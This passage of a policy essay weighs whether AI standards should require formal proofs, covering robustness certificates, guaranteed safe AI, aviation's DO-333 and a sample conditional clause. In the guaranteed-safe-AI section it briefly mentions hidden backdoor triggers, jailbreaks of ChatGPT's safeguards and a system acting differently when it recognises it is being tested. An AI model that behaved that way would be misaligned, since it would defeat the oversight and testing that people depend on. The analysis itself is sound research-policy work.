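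Critics object that proofs of robustness within a small ball around an input cover the wrong set of inputs, because real attackers are not limited to tiny changes and few can alter every pixel at will. Mangal and colleagues reply that robustness within the ball is necessary for using a model safely where security matters, even if it is not sufficient. They argue that if a change no person can see flips a label, the network must be relying on something unrelated to the object. They compare this with a classifier that labels a cat as a dog because there is a tennis ball in the picture. Such a classifier may still score well on ordinary tests.

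Supporters of requiring proofs add that nobody can write a formal definition of "looks the same to a person". If a developer used a second network to judge similarity, an attacker could fool both networks at once. The ball, meaning the set of inputs within a fixed distance of the original, can at least be defined exactly. Researchers have also extended formal verification to some other changes, such as rotations, where they limit the angle instead of the change in pixel values.

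This is the fullest defence of narrow properties, and it fits how standards work, since many requirements in a standard are minimums that do not make a product safe by themselves. But Mangal and colleagues are defending a field of research and do not ask for a mandate. They acknowledge that its practical impact is unclear, that companies deploy vulnerable models anyway, and that few use certified defences. A drafter who wanted to turn their minimum into a requirement would also have to show that failures inside the ball cause harm often enough to justify the effort.

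### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want guarantees about a system's effects on the world, not only about its outputs. Their programme, guaranteed safe AI, has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier establishes that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. In one of their examples, an AI system screens orders for synthetic DNA. The world model relates molecular structures to disease, the specification rules out sequences that could help someone make a pathogen, and the system must verify that the risk from each order is below a cautious limit.

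Proponents argue that tests will not be enough for advanced systems. Testers can miss serious failures. OpenAI had ChatGPT evaluated for months, but users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. A developer or intruder could plant a hidden trigger that is cryptographically hard to detect. Inputs will change over time, partly because AI changes the world, and a system might behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. *Mathematics for Safe AI*, a document from the British government research agency ARIA, also predicts that testing will be too unreliable for certification.

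Dalrymple and colleagues draw an analogy with bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years. A deeper theory of civil engineering later brought failures below 0.4 per cent per decade. This is good evidence for the value of theory, but bridge engineers reduced failures with calculations, safety margins and inspections, not with formal proofs of safety.

Their idea of a guarantee is also wider than formal verification. They rank verifiers from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, which gives a sound bound with a proof short enough for people to check. They accept level 8 or higher, and level 8 requires only a formula for how much of the space of possibilities the checks have covered so far. They describe the approach as part of a portfolio that includes ordinary testing.

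A proof's guarantee depends on the accuracy of the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues give the rule that if the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a guarantee over n steps holds in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. A controller that issues ten commands a second takes 360,000 steps in ten hours. With ε at one in a million, the rule guarantees safety with a probability of only about 70 per cent. To bring the risk down to 10⁻⁹ for the whole period, ε would have to be about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵. Butler and Finelli derived the same figure for the tolerable failure rate per input, and direct testing could not confirm either rate.

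Dalrymple and colleagues argue that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes them explicit, so people can audit them and monitor them while the system runs. They add that a cautious model can allow for a range of behaviour instead of predicting exactly what will happen. Critics reply that proofs about physical harm are still out of reach. Some of the programme's goals are more modest, such as chips that provably work only in a permitted area.

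### Paying for tools and keeping competition fair

Verifiers, trained engineers and shared file formats are useful to every developer once they exist. A firm that pays for them also benefits its rivals, who pay nothing, so each firm has a reason to wait. Requiring proofs would give all firms a reason to buy at the same time, and toolmakers would have a market.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that a developer has to pay for thorough testing again with each new system, whereas good specifications and scalable verification methods, once developed, should make each further system much cheaper to verify. If they are right, the largest cost comes at the start, when no single firm wants to pay it. They do not say that a rule should force this spending.

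Most people who want better tools ask for public money rather than a mandate. In *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World*, Carchidi (2026) calls for machine learning to come with performance guarantees in safety-critical uses, and recommends that the US government coordinate $1.5 billion of research over five years into systems that combine neural networks with explicit rules. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists guaranteed safety by design as a research subject. Researchers have also built some of the shared infrastructure without a mandate, including the annual competition and a common language for stating properties, which reached its second version in *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026). The case for a mandate therefore needs evidence that requiring verification achieves something that grants do not, and the best place to look is the history of mandates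 for ordinary software.

The argument about fair competition is that a firm that proves its product safe can lose sales to a rival that doesn't. In a simple example with two rival firms, a proof costs each firm 10. If only one firm skips the proof, it launches earlier and takes 15 in sales from the other. If both prove their products safe, each gains 12 from greater public trust, leaving it 2 better off than if neither had. But each firm does better by skipping the proof whatever the other does, so neither produces one. A rule that binds both firms prevents either from gaining an advantage this way.

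In an interview, *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (Whitworth, 2025), Stuart Russell says the head of a major AI company is frightened of what an uncontrolled system might do, but cannot slow down because rivals would overtake the company. That account is second-hand and concerns the pace of development, not verification. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* starts from a related premise, that companies take more risks when others bear the consequences, but recommends making them pay for the harm they cause.

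A common testing rule would also protect careful firms, so the reason to prefer proofs is that they are easier to police. A regulator may be unable to repeat a company's tests or judge whether they were honest, but Dalrymple and colleagues note that a few hundred lines of code can check a formal proof, however hard the proof was to find. They compare this with nuclear treaties, which countries could ratify partly because each could verify what the others were doing. A proof requirement works only if it covers every serious competitor, including those abroad, and specifies the property to be proved.

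### Who asks for a rule

Recent work often gives formal methods a central place in safe AI without calling for them to be required. A keynote at the programming languages conference PLDI (2026) called them a "principled foundation" for making frontier AI safer and more useful. *Science of Safe AI* (2025) treats them as one of four fields that need to work together. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (2025) describes them as "essential" where failure would be catastrophic, and notes that NASA spent about $30 million a year on one 400,000-line program to reduce it to 0.01 bugs per thousand lines, compared with 15 to 50 in ordinary software. Idaho National Laboratory's *Grounded Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence for National Security (GRAINS) Workshop Breakout Questions* (2026), the planning document for an August 2026 workshop, aims to inform policy on critical infrastructure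 and says that formal methods could "potentially" provide guaranteed boundaries on AI systems.

Dalrymple and colleagues write that above some threshold of risk or capability, developers should have to demonstrate safety guarantees. They would accept either a proof that harm is impossible or a sound limit on its probability. *Affirmative safety* (2024) also puts the burden of proof on the developer, as mature high-risk industries do, but developers can meet that burden with evidence other than a formal proof.

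Russell comes closest to asking for compulsory proofs. *Stuart Russell IASEAI AMA*, a summary of a question-and-answer session, lists "red lines" that AI systems must not cross, such as copying themselves or advising on biological weapons, along with "pre-deployment proof of compliance". An essay reproduced in the blog post *red lines* (2025) calls for developers to back their safety claims with formal arguments and says that regulation can encourage this. According to AI Brief's *Stuart Russell warns AI regulation may wait for disaster* (2026), Russell called for licences and minimum safety standards for frontier systems in a Guardian column in June 2026.

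These red lines are much harder to formalise than local robustness. Dalrymple and colleagues explain that specifying even "never gives harmful advice" would need a very detailed model of the world, because whether advice does harm depends on who receives it and what they do next. The people who come closest to demanding compulsory proofs therefore want them for properties that nobody yet knows how to state exactly. Mangal and colleagues defend a property that verifiers can already prove, but they do not ask for a rule requiring such proofs.

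## The case against requiring proofs

Opponents of compulsory proofs argue that the theorems concern the wrong thing and that buyers and regulators would rely on them anyway. They rarely dispute the mathematics. Most of these critics, like most supporters, were writing about research or engineering practice rather than standards, so it isn't obvious which of their arguments count against requiring proofs.

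### Certificates for wrong answers

Researchers usually describe a robustness certificate as the distance to the nearest adversarial example. Cullen and colleagues, who develop certification methods themselves, object that this is true only if the network's answer is correct. Researchers can check the answer in a laboratory, where test images come with labels, but a deployer usually can't. If an attacker has already altered the image, the certificate may give the distance back to the correct answer. Their first theorem is that a certificate gives no information about whether anyone has tampered with the input.

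An altered input can get a larger certificate than the original could. Suppose a photograph of a stop sign lies 0.5 from the boundary with "speed limit", on the correct side. An attacker moves it 1.2 straight across, so it now lies 0.7 inside the wrong region. If no other boundary is closer, a sound verifier will certify "speed limit" for any radius below 0.7. Cullen and colleagues accept that altered inputs may tend to have small certificates because they often lie close to a boundary, but they call this a heuristic with no theory behind it. They consider only the absence of a certificate a dependable signal.

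The extreme case is a classifier that gives every input the same label. If that label has a probability of 0.75 under random noise, the runner-up has 0.25 and σ is 0.5, the formula for randomized smoothing certifies every possible input within a radius of about 0.34.

The certificate may also use a different distance from the attacker's. Cullen and colleagues show that for an image with d colour values, a Euclidean certificate of radius r covers an attacker who may change every value at once only up to

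r/√d per value.

A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 colour values, so a radius of 0.5 covers a change of about 0.0013 in every value. That is a third of the smallest brightness step an ordinary image file can record.

Cullen and colleagues conclude that certificates "may provide more security theater than actual security". They fear that deployers who believe a model is certifiably robust will see no need for other protections, although the certificate does not cover rotated images, hidden triggers planted during training or theft of the model. VIPER, a British microprocessor, is a loose precedent, since its advertised formal verification led to a lawsuit. Certificates can also help attackers by showing them regions where no change to the input will change the label, so that they can search elsewhere. Cullen and colleagues therefore want only trusted people to see them. That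 restriction is awkward for a standard meant to let outsiders check a developer's claims, though a developer could disclose only the totals for a test set.

In the full title of their paper, they write that certified robustness does not "(yet)" imply security, and much of the paper is about what would change that. They want organisations to treat a certificate as one signal of risk within continuous security management, and researchers to study what users expect from a certified model. They want papers to report memory use, running time and how far the work can be split across processors, so that practitioners can compare methods. The annual verification competition does some of this for bound propagation but leaves out randomized smoothing. They also want researchers to test on data that resemble real uses and explain what a radius means there, since a ball of radius 2 might contain every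 image in a collection or only one. They ask too for larger certificates that cover several kinds of distance, methods for systems other than classifiers, and open code that outsiders can audit. Anyone writing a standard that required certificates today would have to settle many of these matters themselves.

Verified robust accuracy, the measure that Mangal and colleagues use, gives no credit for wrong answers, so the constant classifier would score 10 per cent on a test set with ten equally common labels. A standard could set a minimum for this score instead of counting certificates. The live checks that Mangal and colleagues describe would also help. In the stop-sign example, an attacker limited to a distance of 0.6 could push the photograph only 0.1 past the boundary, and a check at radius 0.6 would reject the altered photograph.

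Cullen and colleagues are right that a certificate offers no protection against an attacker who does not stay within the certified radius. They concede that partial protection is still an improvement, but think security theatre is the more likely result while people present certificates as guarantees. This is a prediction about how deployers behave, and they name no deployer who has dropped other defences because of a certificate.

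### Proofs about symbols, harms in the world

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues against a much broader claim than local robustness. He criticises the guaranteed safe AI programme of Dalrymple and colleagues and a related proposal by the researchers Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro. Dickson takes both to promise proofs about physical events, such as a proof that a drone will not hurt anyone.

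Dickson argues that a proof follows from rules about symbols, and that nobody has a complete set of such rules for physics, chemistry or biology. When the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, its engineers had used a formal tool to show that the landing software would not fail because of its own bugs, but they had proved nothing about the landing itself. Dickson cites an analysis in which programming and software failures make up about 20 per cent of the risk of losing a Mars mission, so perfect code would still leave about 80 per cent of that risk.

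The gap is wider for the harms that worry AI safety researchers most. Dickson argues that precisely predicting whether a new virus would harm people requires simulating it inside a human body over several years. In 2022, a leading research group simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single, deliberately simple cell, and a body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also need data on the body's starting state. Google scientists needed years to map a millionth of a human brain, and the map took up 1.4 petabytes. Dickson expected AI to help find proofs, but not to help build such models until it was too late. AI systems have since become far better at proving theorems, but this doesn't solve the harder problem of building the models.

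Dickson also doubts that outsiders could use the proofs. A buyer would have to establish that the physical machine matches the one described in the proof and has no manufacturing defect or back door. Someone using a chatbot on a company's server can't check this at all.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that proving a system safe relative to a world model only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather developers put that effort into threat modelling, which means asking directly what could go wrong and why.

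Proponents reply in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a world model can support a proof without being exact, as long as every claim in it is true. The model might include only the claim that a temperature stays below 50 degrees. If that is correct, and the system is safe at every temperature below 50, nobody needs to predict the temperature. They would add a monitor that compares the running system with the model and hands control to a cautious backup when the two diverge. The verifier then only has to show that, over the next few steps, the backup could still bring the system to safety. Martinez Suñe adds that Dickson misdescribes the goal, since Dalrymple and colleagues seek a limit on the probability of failure, not a failure rate of zero.

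A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* finds it "risible" to claim that world models can be both sound and tight enough to be useful, and argues that a real guarantee would make a monitor pointless. The complaint about monitors is weak, because the guarantee depends on the world model, which the monitor checks. The doubt about feasibility is harder to answer. One of the proponents' own examples is a table-tennis robot trained in a simulation that represented the bat's soft rubber with three extra springs. The robot could beat most people, but the simulation had no certified limit on its error.

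Little of this applies to a rule about local robustness, which is a claim about a network's arithmetic and so about symbols. Dickson approves of using formal tools to find faults in code and expects them to help make cars and drones safer. The essay is a strong argument against requiring proof of no physical harm, but it mainly shows that most of the risk would lie outside the proof if a rule required only a narrow property of a controller.

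### Accidents in which every part works

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, would object even to the narrow rule. She contrasts reliability engineering, which concentrates on accidents caused by failing components, with system safety, which deals with a broader class. Many of these accidents happen even though every component meets its specification, because the components interact in a way nobody planned for.

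In a column for Communications of the ACM, Leveson argues that safety belongs to the whole system in its surroundings, so a system can be unsafe even if each component is safe in isolation. Her example is the inertial reference software from the Ariane 4 rocket, which was safe there, but when engineers reused it in Ariane 5, the rocket exploded.

A human or computer controller acts on a model of the machine's state, and Leveson finds that accidents most often happen when that model is wrong. If the software wrongly registers a stall, it may carry out a stall recovery correctly and endanger an aircraft that was flying normally. An open-loop proof about that software could still be correct, since the output is right for the input it received. The prototype collision-avoidance networks on which researchers first tried Reluplex can fail in closed loop, even though several of their properties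 have been proved.

Leveson read reports on hundreds of software-related accidents over 40 years and claims that none was caused by faulty implementation of correct, complete and safe requirements, and that formal verification would have prevented none of them. The requirements themselves were unsafe. A verifier can show only that two formal descriptions agree, so a proof won't cover a hazard that engineers leave out of the requirements.

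The same objection applies to testing. Leveson points out that tests, like proofs, compare software only with its requirements, and that nobody can run every test, because a single aircraft collision-avoidance system, TCAS, has an estimated 10⁴⁰ states. Simulators omit whatever their designers did not think of. Leveson recommends starting from the hazards of the whole system, including its operators and the organisations around it, and deriving the software's requirements from those. The objection therefore counts against any standard that covers only the component, whatever method it prescribes.

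Omohundro agrees that safety is a systems issue but concludes that engineers should model every level of the system formally, and that carmakers should supply certificates of the whole analysis that a computer can check. This would require complete models of physical systems, which Dickson and Leveson both say do not exist.

A better reply to Leveson is that her evidence comes mostly from conventional software, which people write to meet requirements. A network trained on examples may fail to do what its developers wanted even when the requirement is clear, so implementation errors, which were rare in Leveson's accidents, could be common in networks. The argument also separates choosing requirements from proving that software meets them more than is necessary. A proof about the Ariane 4 software would have had to state the range of inputs it covered, and an engineer could have compared that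 range with Ariane 5's flight path.

Some evidence also suggests that improving a component helps the system. Mangal and colleagues cite studies of camera-guided machines in which more accurate perception led to stronger formal guarantees for the whole machine. In practice, networks trained for robustness also tended to be more accurate on the inputs where they were robust. This is a correlation, but it suggests how a proof about one component could contribute to a safety case for the whole machine.

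### What a rule would do to the field

Even someone who values the proofs might doubt that a standard should demand them. Under the ISO/IEC drafting rules (2021), committees must base requirements on performance rather than design whenever possible. A standard for tables, for example, should set criteria for strength and stability instead of calling for four wooden legs. A clause that demands a formal proof prescribes a method, and the method is still changing quickly. Cullen and colleagues describe certification research as at a low level of technology readiness. Mangal and colleagues reported in 2023 that the best verified robust accuracy on common image benchmarks had risen by more than half within a few years. A standard written before that rise might have set a threshold that was soon too low, or required a technique that developers would have abandoned.

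A good reply draws on the same drafting rules, which forbid committees to specify a product's stability or reliability if no known test can verify the claim in a reasonably short time. Tests cannot establish robustness over a continuous set of inputs, so a committee that wants to require it must accept proofs. The rules also let committees regulate the process where necessary, as with inspections of pressure vessels. However, a verifier may run for hours and return "unknown", in which case the committee has no quick check either.

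A rule would also favour networks small enough to verify. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) describes verifying networks of more than a few million neurons as still a challenge. Mangal and colleagues note that the standard attention mechanism in transformers, the design behind today's language models, has no Lipschitz bound, so the fastest kind of certificate is unavailable. A developer who needed a proof would have a reason to choose a smaller or older design even if a larger one made fewer mistakes. This could make networks less robust, since several studies that Mangal and colleagues cite found that robust networks need more capacity.

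Supporters can answer that the limit on the size of networks that can be verified is rising. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, for instance, is about spreading the work over many processors. Mangal and colleagues also cite a theorem by their co-author Klas Leino. If inputs with different labels lie far enough apart, some function classifies them all correctly and robustly, and a simple Lipschitz check can establish its exact robustness. The theorem does not guarantee that training will find such a function, and approximating it takes more capacity than robustness alone requires. Supporters can also welcome the pressure towards smaller networks, since an aircraft should perhaps use a small network if it can do the job and engineers can prove things about it.

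Developers would also have an incentive to prove whatever is easiest. *The CAISAR Platform* (2025), a paper on a tool for specifying and verifying machine-learning models, argues that research still centres on local robustness, which is well defined even for images and text. The designers of VNN-LIB, the field's common language for properties, also built it around local robustness. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) classes local robustness as a geometric property, which depends on the distances between inputs and not on what the data mean. Writing properties that do depend on meaning, such as those of the collision-avoidance networks, requires knowledge of the application. If a rule required only "a proof", most developers would probably prove a geometric property.

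A developer who was free to set the radius ε, the largest input change that the proof covers, could choose a very small one. As ε shrinks towards zero, verified robust accuracy rises towards ordinary accuracy, because almost every correctly labelled input is robust to a small enough change. The developer could therefore present what is nearly an ordinary test score as a verified one.

A standard could itself specify the property to be proved and the radius within which it must hold. This could work in a field that has agreed on what its machines must never do, such as aircraft collision avoidance. But a general standard would have to cover loan decisions, medical scans and warehouse robots, and its drafters would be choosing properties for products they had never seen. If Leveson is right, engineers often get the requirements wrong even for products they know well.

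## The case for requiring proofs only under stated conditions

Drafters have several options between requiring proofs from every developer and ignoring proofs altogether. They can accept a proof in place of some tests, or require a safety claim and accept any convincing evidence for it. They can also require proofs only for certain networks, or ask developers who have no proof to explain why. These options differ most in what a developer has to do when the verifier returns "unknown".

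| Position | The developer's duty | If the verifier returns "unknown" |
|---|---|---|
| Permit proofs | Meet each verification objective by testing or, for some objectives, by proof | Run the tests that the proof would have replaced |
| Require the claim | Justify a stated safety claim with evidence | Find other evidence or make a weaker claim |
| Require proofs under conditions | Prove a stated property if the network meets the conditions | Change the network, or stop it from acting on the unproved inputs |
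| Comply or explain | Prove the property or record why not | Record the attempt and justify relying on other evidence |

Rushby (1995) gives an early statement of the permissive view in *Formal Methods and their Role in the Certification of Critical Systems*, which grew out of a chapter for a handbook for American aircraft certifiers. Rushby covers the weaknesses of formal methods as well as their benefits, and suggests what certifiers should consider "when formal methods are offered in support of certification". The certifier assesses a proof if the applicant chooses to offer one. In a more technical companion, *Formal Methods and the Certification of Critical Systems*, Rushby (1993) adds that the applicant and certifier have to agree on how to check that a formal specification means what the engineers intended.

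### Proofs in place of some tests

Aviation has the most developed version of this approach. DO-178C, the guidance for software on commercial aircraft, came out in late 2011 with a supplement on formal methods called DO-333. Its 1992 predecessor, DO-178B, mentioned formal methods only as a possible alternative, and applicants had to persuade the authorities to accept them. According to Joyce's *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* (2011), persuading them was apparently not easy even for Airbus, which earned credit for proofs on the A380. Joyce also quotes a user of the old guidance who did not want formal methods "recommended", but needed to know how to handle them if a project used them. NASA's *DO 330 case studies RC* explains that under DO-333, applicants can earn credit without first justifying formal methods as an alternative.

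*Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context*, by Brown, Delseny and colleagues, describes how the drafting group expected applicants to earn that credit. The applicant has to justify the soundness of the method and every assumption behind the proof, such as the range of values a sensor can send. A reviewer then checks that the formal version of each requirement is conservative, meaning that whatever is true of the formal version is also true of the real thing. In an example from Joyce, a controller takes inputs x, y and z, and an engineer simplifies the model by leaving out y. In one such model, a tool could prove that the power stays off after z until x arrives. This is false of the controller, because y can also turn the power on.

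Most proofs are about source code, but the aircraft runs the object code that a compiler produces from it. The applicant therefore has to show that the proved property still holds for the object code.

The hardest part is replacing coverage analysis. When engineers rely on tests, they measure which parts of the code the tests have run. A part that never ran may point to a missing test, a missing requirement or code that should not be there. A proof runs no code, so DO-333 substitutes other checks. Moy and Ledinot (2013), in *Testing or Formal Verification*, describe them:

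- The applicant proves each requirement in full and verifies the assumptions.
- The requirements specify an output for every input condition, and the input conditions for every output.
- No output depends on an input that the design did not intend it to depend on.
- A review looks for code that serves no requirement.

Under the draft that Brown and colleagues describe, an applicant who cannot show that the requirements are complete has to go back to ordinary coverage analysis.

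Developers who use proofs still have to do much testing. Brown and colleagues write that testing "will always remain mandatory" and will be the main way of verifying the executable code. Airbus used proofs instead of unit tests, which check one small piece of code at a time, for parts of the software on the A380, A350 and A400M. It still tested how the pieces worked together, including their timing and behaviour on the hardware. Joyce reports that the drafters thought it practical to establish coverage of a component by proof or by testing, but not by a mixture. A developer with no substitute for coverage analysis might therefore have to do almost as much testing as before.

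Permitting proofs without requiring them can still give companies a strong incentive to use them. Moy and Ledinot report that proofs took Airbus less effort overall than unit testing. At Dassault, which used proofs experimentally on flight control software, an expert needed about a month to set up the analysis, which then saved about a month of work on each release.

Drafters could not copy DO-333 unchanged for neural networks. A reviewer can trace a line of code to a requirement, but usually can't do this for one weight among thousands. No one can specify the required output for every possible photograph, either. DO-333 fits best where a network replaces a conventional controller that already has a full specification. Applicants with conventional software also have worked examples to follow, such as the flight guidance system in Cofer and Miller's *DO 333 case studies*.

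### Requiring the claim and leaving the method open

The US National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) found too little data on which methods work to judge software dependable by how it was built. It concluded that mandating particular processes could not achieve dependability, even if they worked well in some situations. By then, Britain's defence ministry had also moved from requiring formal methods to setting goals.

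The committee wanted regulators to treat software as "guilty until proven innocent". The developer would have to make an explicit claim about the system's real-world effects, state the assumptions behind it, and supply evidence that an independent reviewer could assess.

The distinction between a claim about the world and a property of the software matters for proofs. Suppose a neural network sets the speed of a warehouse vehicle. The people nearby need the vehicle to stop before it reaches them. A verifier can prove something about the network's output, for instance that it never commands more than 2 metres per second when the nearest obstacle is between 2 and 3 metres away. If the vehicle travels at speed v, takes t seconds to respond and then slows at a rate a, its stopping distance is

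v·t + v²/(2a).

With v = 2, t = 0.5 and a = 2, the vehicle needs 2 metres and stops just in time. On a wet floor, where a might be only 1, it needs 3 metres and can hit someone standing 2.5 metres away, even though the proof is still correct. A developer who has to justify the real-world claim must therefore also supply evidence about brakes and floors, which a rule requiring only the proof would leave out.

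In 2007, a National Research Council committee wrote that testing alone rarely establishes high levels of dependability. It still insisted on extensive tests, even for software that someone had proved correct, because tests exercise the whole system and can expose a false assumption. The committee acknowledged that formal methods had been effective only for small and medium-sized critical systems. But it thought they might be the cheapest option for systems that must be highly dependable, because the cost of traditional methods rises so steeply as the required dependability increases.

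So a rule that leaves the method open may still force developers to use proofs when the stakes are high enough. Rushby's 1993 report explains where aviation's target of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour comes from. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, accumulates about 10⁷ hours. If ten systems each have ten ways of failing catastrophically, and none should happen in the life of the fleet, each can have a rate of about

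1/(10⁷ × 100) = 10⁻⁹ per hour.

Assessors apply this figure to whole systems, not to the software inside them. Since testing cannot confirm a rate this low, a developer who claims a network meets a comparable target needs evidence beyond testing.

Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) apply this approach to trained networks in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*. Their method, AMLAS, was developed at the University of York. It has six stages, from defining the network's role in the system to deploying it, and developers add to a safety case at each stage. Developers verify the network with tests and can add formal verification where the network and the requirement allow it. Paterson and colleagues consider current formal verification methods unable to handle many industrial networks. A developer who offers a proof must also argue that the formal property captures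 the safety requirement and that the formal model adequately represents the network and its surroundings.

One example is a network that recognises road signs in fog. A tool adds simulated fog to images and finds the level at which the network no longer meets its safety requirement. In the illustrative results, that level is 0.5. If the fog in normal operation stays below 0.5, the developer can argue that the network is robust enough. A fog limit is easier to relate to driving than a limit on pixel values, but the guarantee covers only the images in the verification set, so the developer needs other evidence that those images represent conditions on the road.

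### Requiring proofs for small networks with physical inputs

Supporters of a narrow mandate accept most of this but think developers should have to provide a proof in some cases. Khlaaf and Ryan do not propose a mandate, but their guidance for developers, *2.3.3 Verification of the learned model*, helps to identify those cases. They call Reluplex promising for networks that take over well-specified tasks. They do not think such tools suit perception systems such as cameras, whose specifications have no clear bounds. They also find it unclear what safety claim a proof of robustness around individual inputs could support, because nobody can predict all future inputs.

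A network with few inputs is easier to verify over its whole operating range. If a verifier cuts the range of each of k inputs into m slices, it has

mᵏ boxes to check.

Dividing the ranges of three inputs into 20 slices each gives 8,000 boxes, which a computer could check one by one. With thirty inputs, there are about 10³⁹ boxes. Good verifiers avoid most of these cuts, but checking every box is a practical fallback only for small problems. Physical inputs also have limits that an engineer can justify. The warehouse vehicle's distance sensor might read from 0 to 30 metres, and a proof can cover that whole range instead of just small regions around recorded readings.

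The property to be proved should come from a hazard analysis, a study of how the system could cause harm. Grese and Pasareanu's guidance, also titled *2.3.3 Verification of the learned model*, describes a network that predicts whether a driver will react slowly, at medium speed or fast. A verifier can prove that small changes to the input will never make the network label a fast driver as slow. But if the car uses the prediction to decide when to hand back control, the dangerous mistake may be labelling a slow driver as fast. The verifier can attempt either proof, so engineers need the hazard analysis to know which one to ask for.

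Engineers normally treat some parts of a system more rigorously than others. SRI International (1994) noted in slides that most disciplines concerned with critical systems grade software components by how critical they are. DO-178B, for example, has five levels, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic for the aircraft, down to E. A standard for neural networks could require proofs only at the top level, and only for networks that verifiers can handle.

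### Comply or explain

Under a comply-or-explain rule, the developer must either prove the property or record why that was not possible. This differs from simply permitting proof because proof is the default. The National Research Council came close to such a rule when it wrote that developers would have to justify any departure from best practice, but it did not make proof the default.

IEC 61508 has a similar mechanism, which grades techniques. *The Use of Formal Methods* describes formal methods as apparently "highly recommended" for the most critical software. A developer who omits a highly recommended technique should record the reasons and agree on them with the assessor.

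The rule depends on which explanations are accepted for not providing a proof. A developer has a good reason if the verifier still returns "unknown" after an agreed number of hours on stated hardware, or if there is no formal definition of what the network should recognise, such as a dog. A counterexample is not a good reason, so the developer then has to change the network, or show that the input cannot occur or that the output does no harm. Publishing the explanations would also show which networks current verifiers cannot handle, and would supply some of the data on methods that the National Research Council found missing.

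### An illustrative clause

The following clause is an illustration of a conditional mandate and does not come from any standard. Its numerical limits are placeholders.

> If hazard analysis shows that a network's output could cause death or serious injury, and the network has at most 1,000 neurons and at most ten inputs, all physical measurements, the developer shall prove that the output stays within the limits set by that analysis for every input in the stated set. The developer shall record the property and the hazard it addresses; the input set and the evidence for its limits; the network file's cryptographic hash and the deployment hardware; the verifier, its version and any independent check of the proof; the inputs and hazards that the proof does not cover; and the tests still required, including whole-system tests. A backup controller shall take over on any input that the proof does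 not cover.

The opening conditions limit the clause to products that suit proofs, which addresses the complaint that a general standard would impose proofs on products that do not. A camera network or a system that ranks job applicants would fall outside the clause. Supporters of mandates would also get more than they would from a standard that only permits proofs, because a developer whose product meets the conditions could not rely on tests alone.

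Linking the property to a hazard partly answers Leveson's objection that most accidents begin with bad requirements. A reviewer can check the property against the hazard analysis, though that analysis can still be wrong. The link also prevents developers from choosing whichever property is easiest to prove. Requiring evidence for the limits of the input set guards against shrinking the set until the proof succeeds. For the warehouse vehicle, the developer would have to show that the sensor cannot report values outside the stated range, or that the system detects them when it does.

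A cryptographic hash is a short code computed from a file, and in practice any change to the file changes the code. With the hash on record, an inspector can notice if a developer verifies one version of the network and ships another. A retrained network needs a new proof. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) addresses the same problem and proposes connecting the evidence from design, operation and later updates, so that the safety argument can change with the system. Recording the hardware matters because computers round numbers differently, and recording the verifier lets others repeat the run. An independent check helps with one of Joyce's worries about DO-333, which was that nobody had settled what evidence of soundness an applicant should give a regulator.

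The list of what the proof does not cover is meant to prevent false assurance. A buyer would learn from it, for example, that the proof assumed a dry floor. The tests address the fear that proofs will displace other evidence, and they follow the National Research Council's advice to test software even after proving it correct.

The backup controller handles "unknown" results. Grese and Pasareanu suggest using the verified regions as guards while the system runs, so that the vehicle could slow to a crawl if an input falls outside them. This works only where a safe fallback exists. Braking to a halt is reasonable in a warehouse but may be dangerous on a motorway. The backup also needs its own safety argument.

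### Objections from both sides

People who want a general mandate can object that discretion lets weak evidence through. A safety case needs a competent reviewer, and the National Research Council expected its approach to demand expertise that was in short supply. Under comply or explain, "no suitable tool was available" could become a standard paragraph that nobody challenges. Independent reviewers and published explanations would help, but the reviewers need funding and the authority to reject submissions.

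Fixed limits can also reward developers for making a network harder to verify. A developer could avoid the clause above by adding an eleventh input or a few hundred neurons. Drafters could remove most of that incentive by applying a comply-or-explain rule to larger networks with the same hazards. The developer would then have to explain why a smaller network would not do the job.

Opponents of mandates have the opposite worry, that the conditions will loosen until they cover almost everything. Verifiers are improving, so a committee will face pressure to raise the limit on neurons. Buyers may also demand proofs for systems outside the clause's scope because they take a proof for a general mark of quality. Joyce noted that other industries often consult DO-178B, since very little of it is specific to aircraft, and expected DO-333 to become a model for other fields too. A clause written for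 simple controllers could spread in the same way to camera systems, where the available proofs might cover only tiny changes to pixels.

A committee can slow this spread by requiring proofs only for named applications and requiring evidence before it adds another. For each addition, it could ask for a property that hazard analysts agree on and trial results showing how often verifiers finish. Extending the rule would then take longer when the tools improve, which supporters of a wider mandate would consider a drawback.

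## Whether provable properties bear on safety

The dispute about mandates is partly a factual one about how much proving a property of a network shows about the safety of the machine that uses it. The best-studied example is ACAS Xu, a system that advises drones how to turn to avoid other aircraft. Researchers first tried the verifier Reluplex on prototype networks for this system.

### Ten properties of a collision-avoidance system

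Engineers first built ACAS Xu as a table that lists the best advice for each combination of sensor readings. The table takes up more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware, so they trained 45 small networks to reproduce it in less than 3 megabytes.

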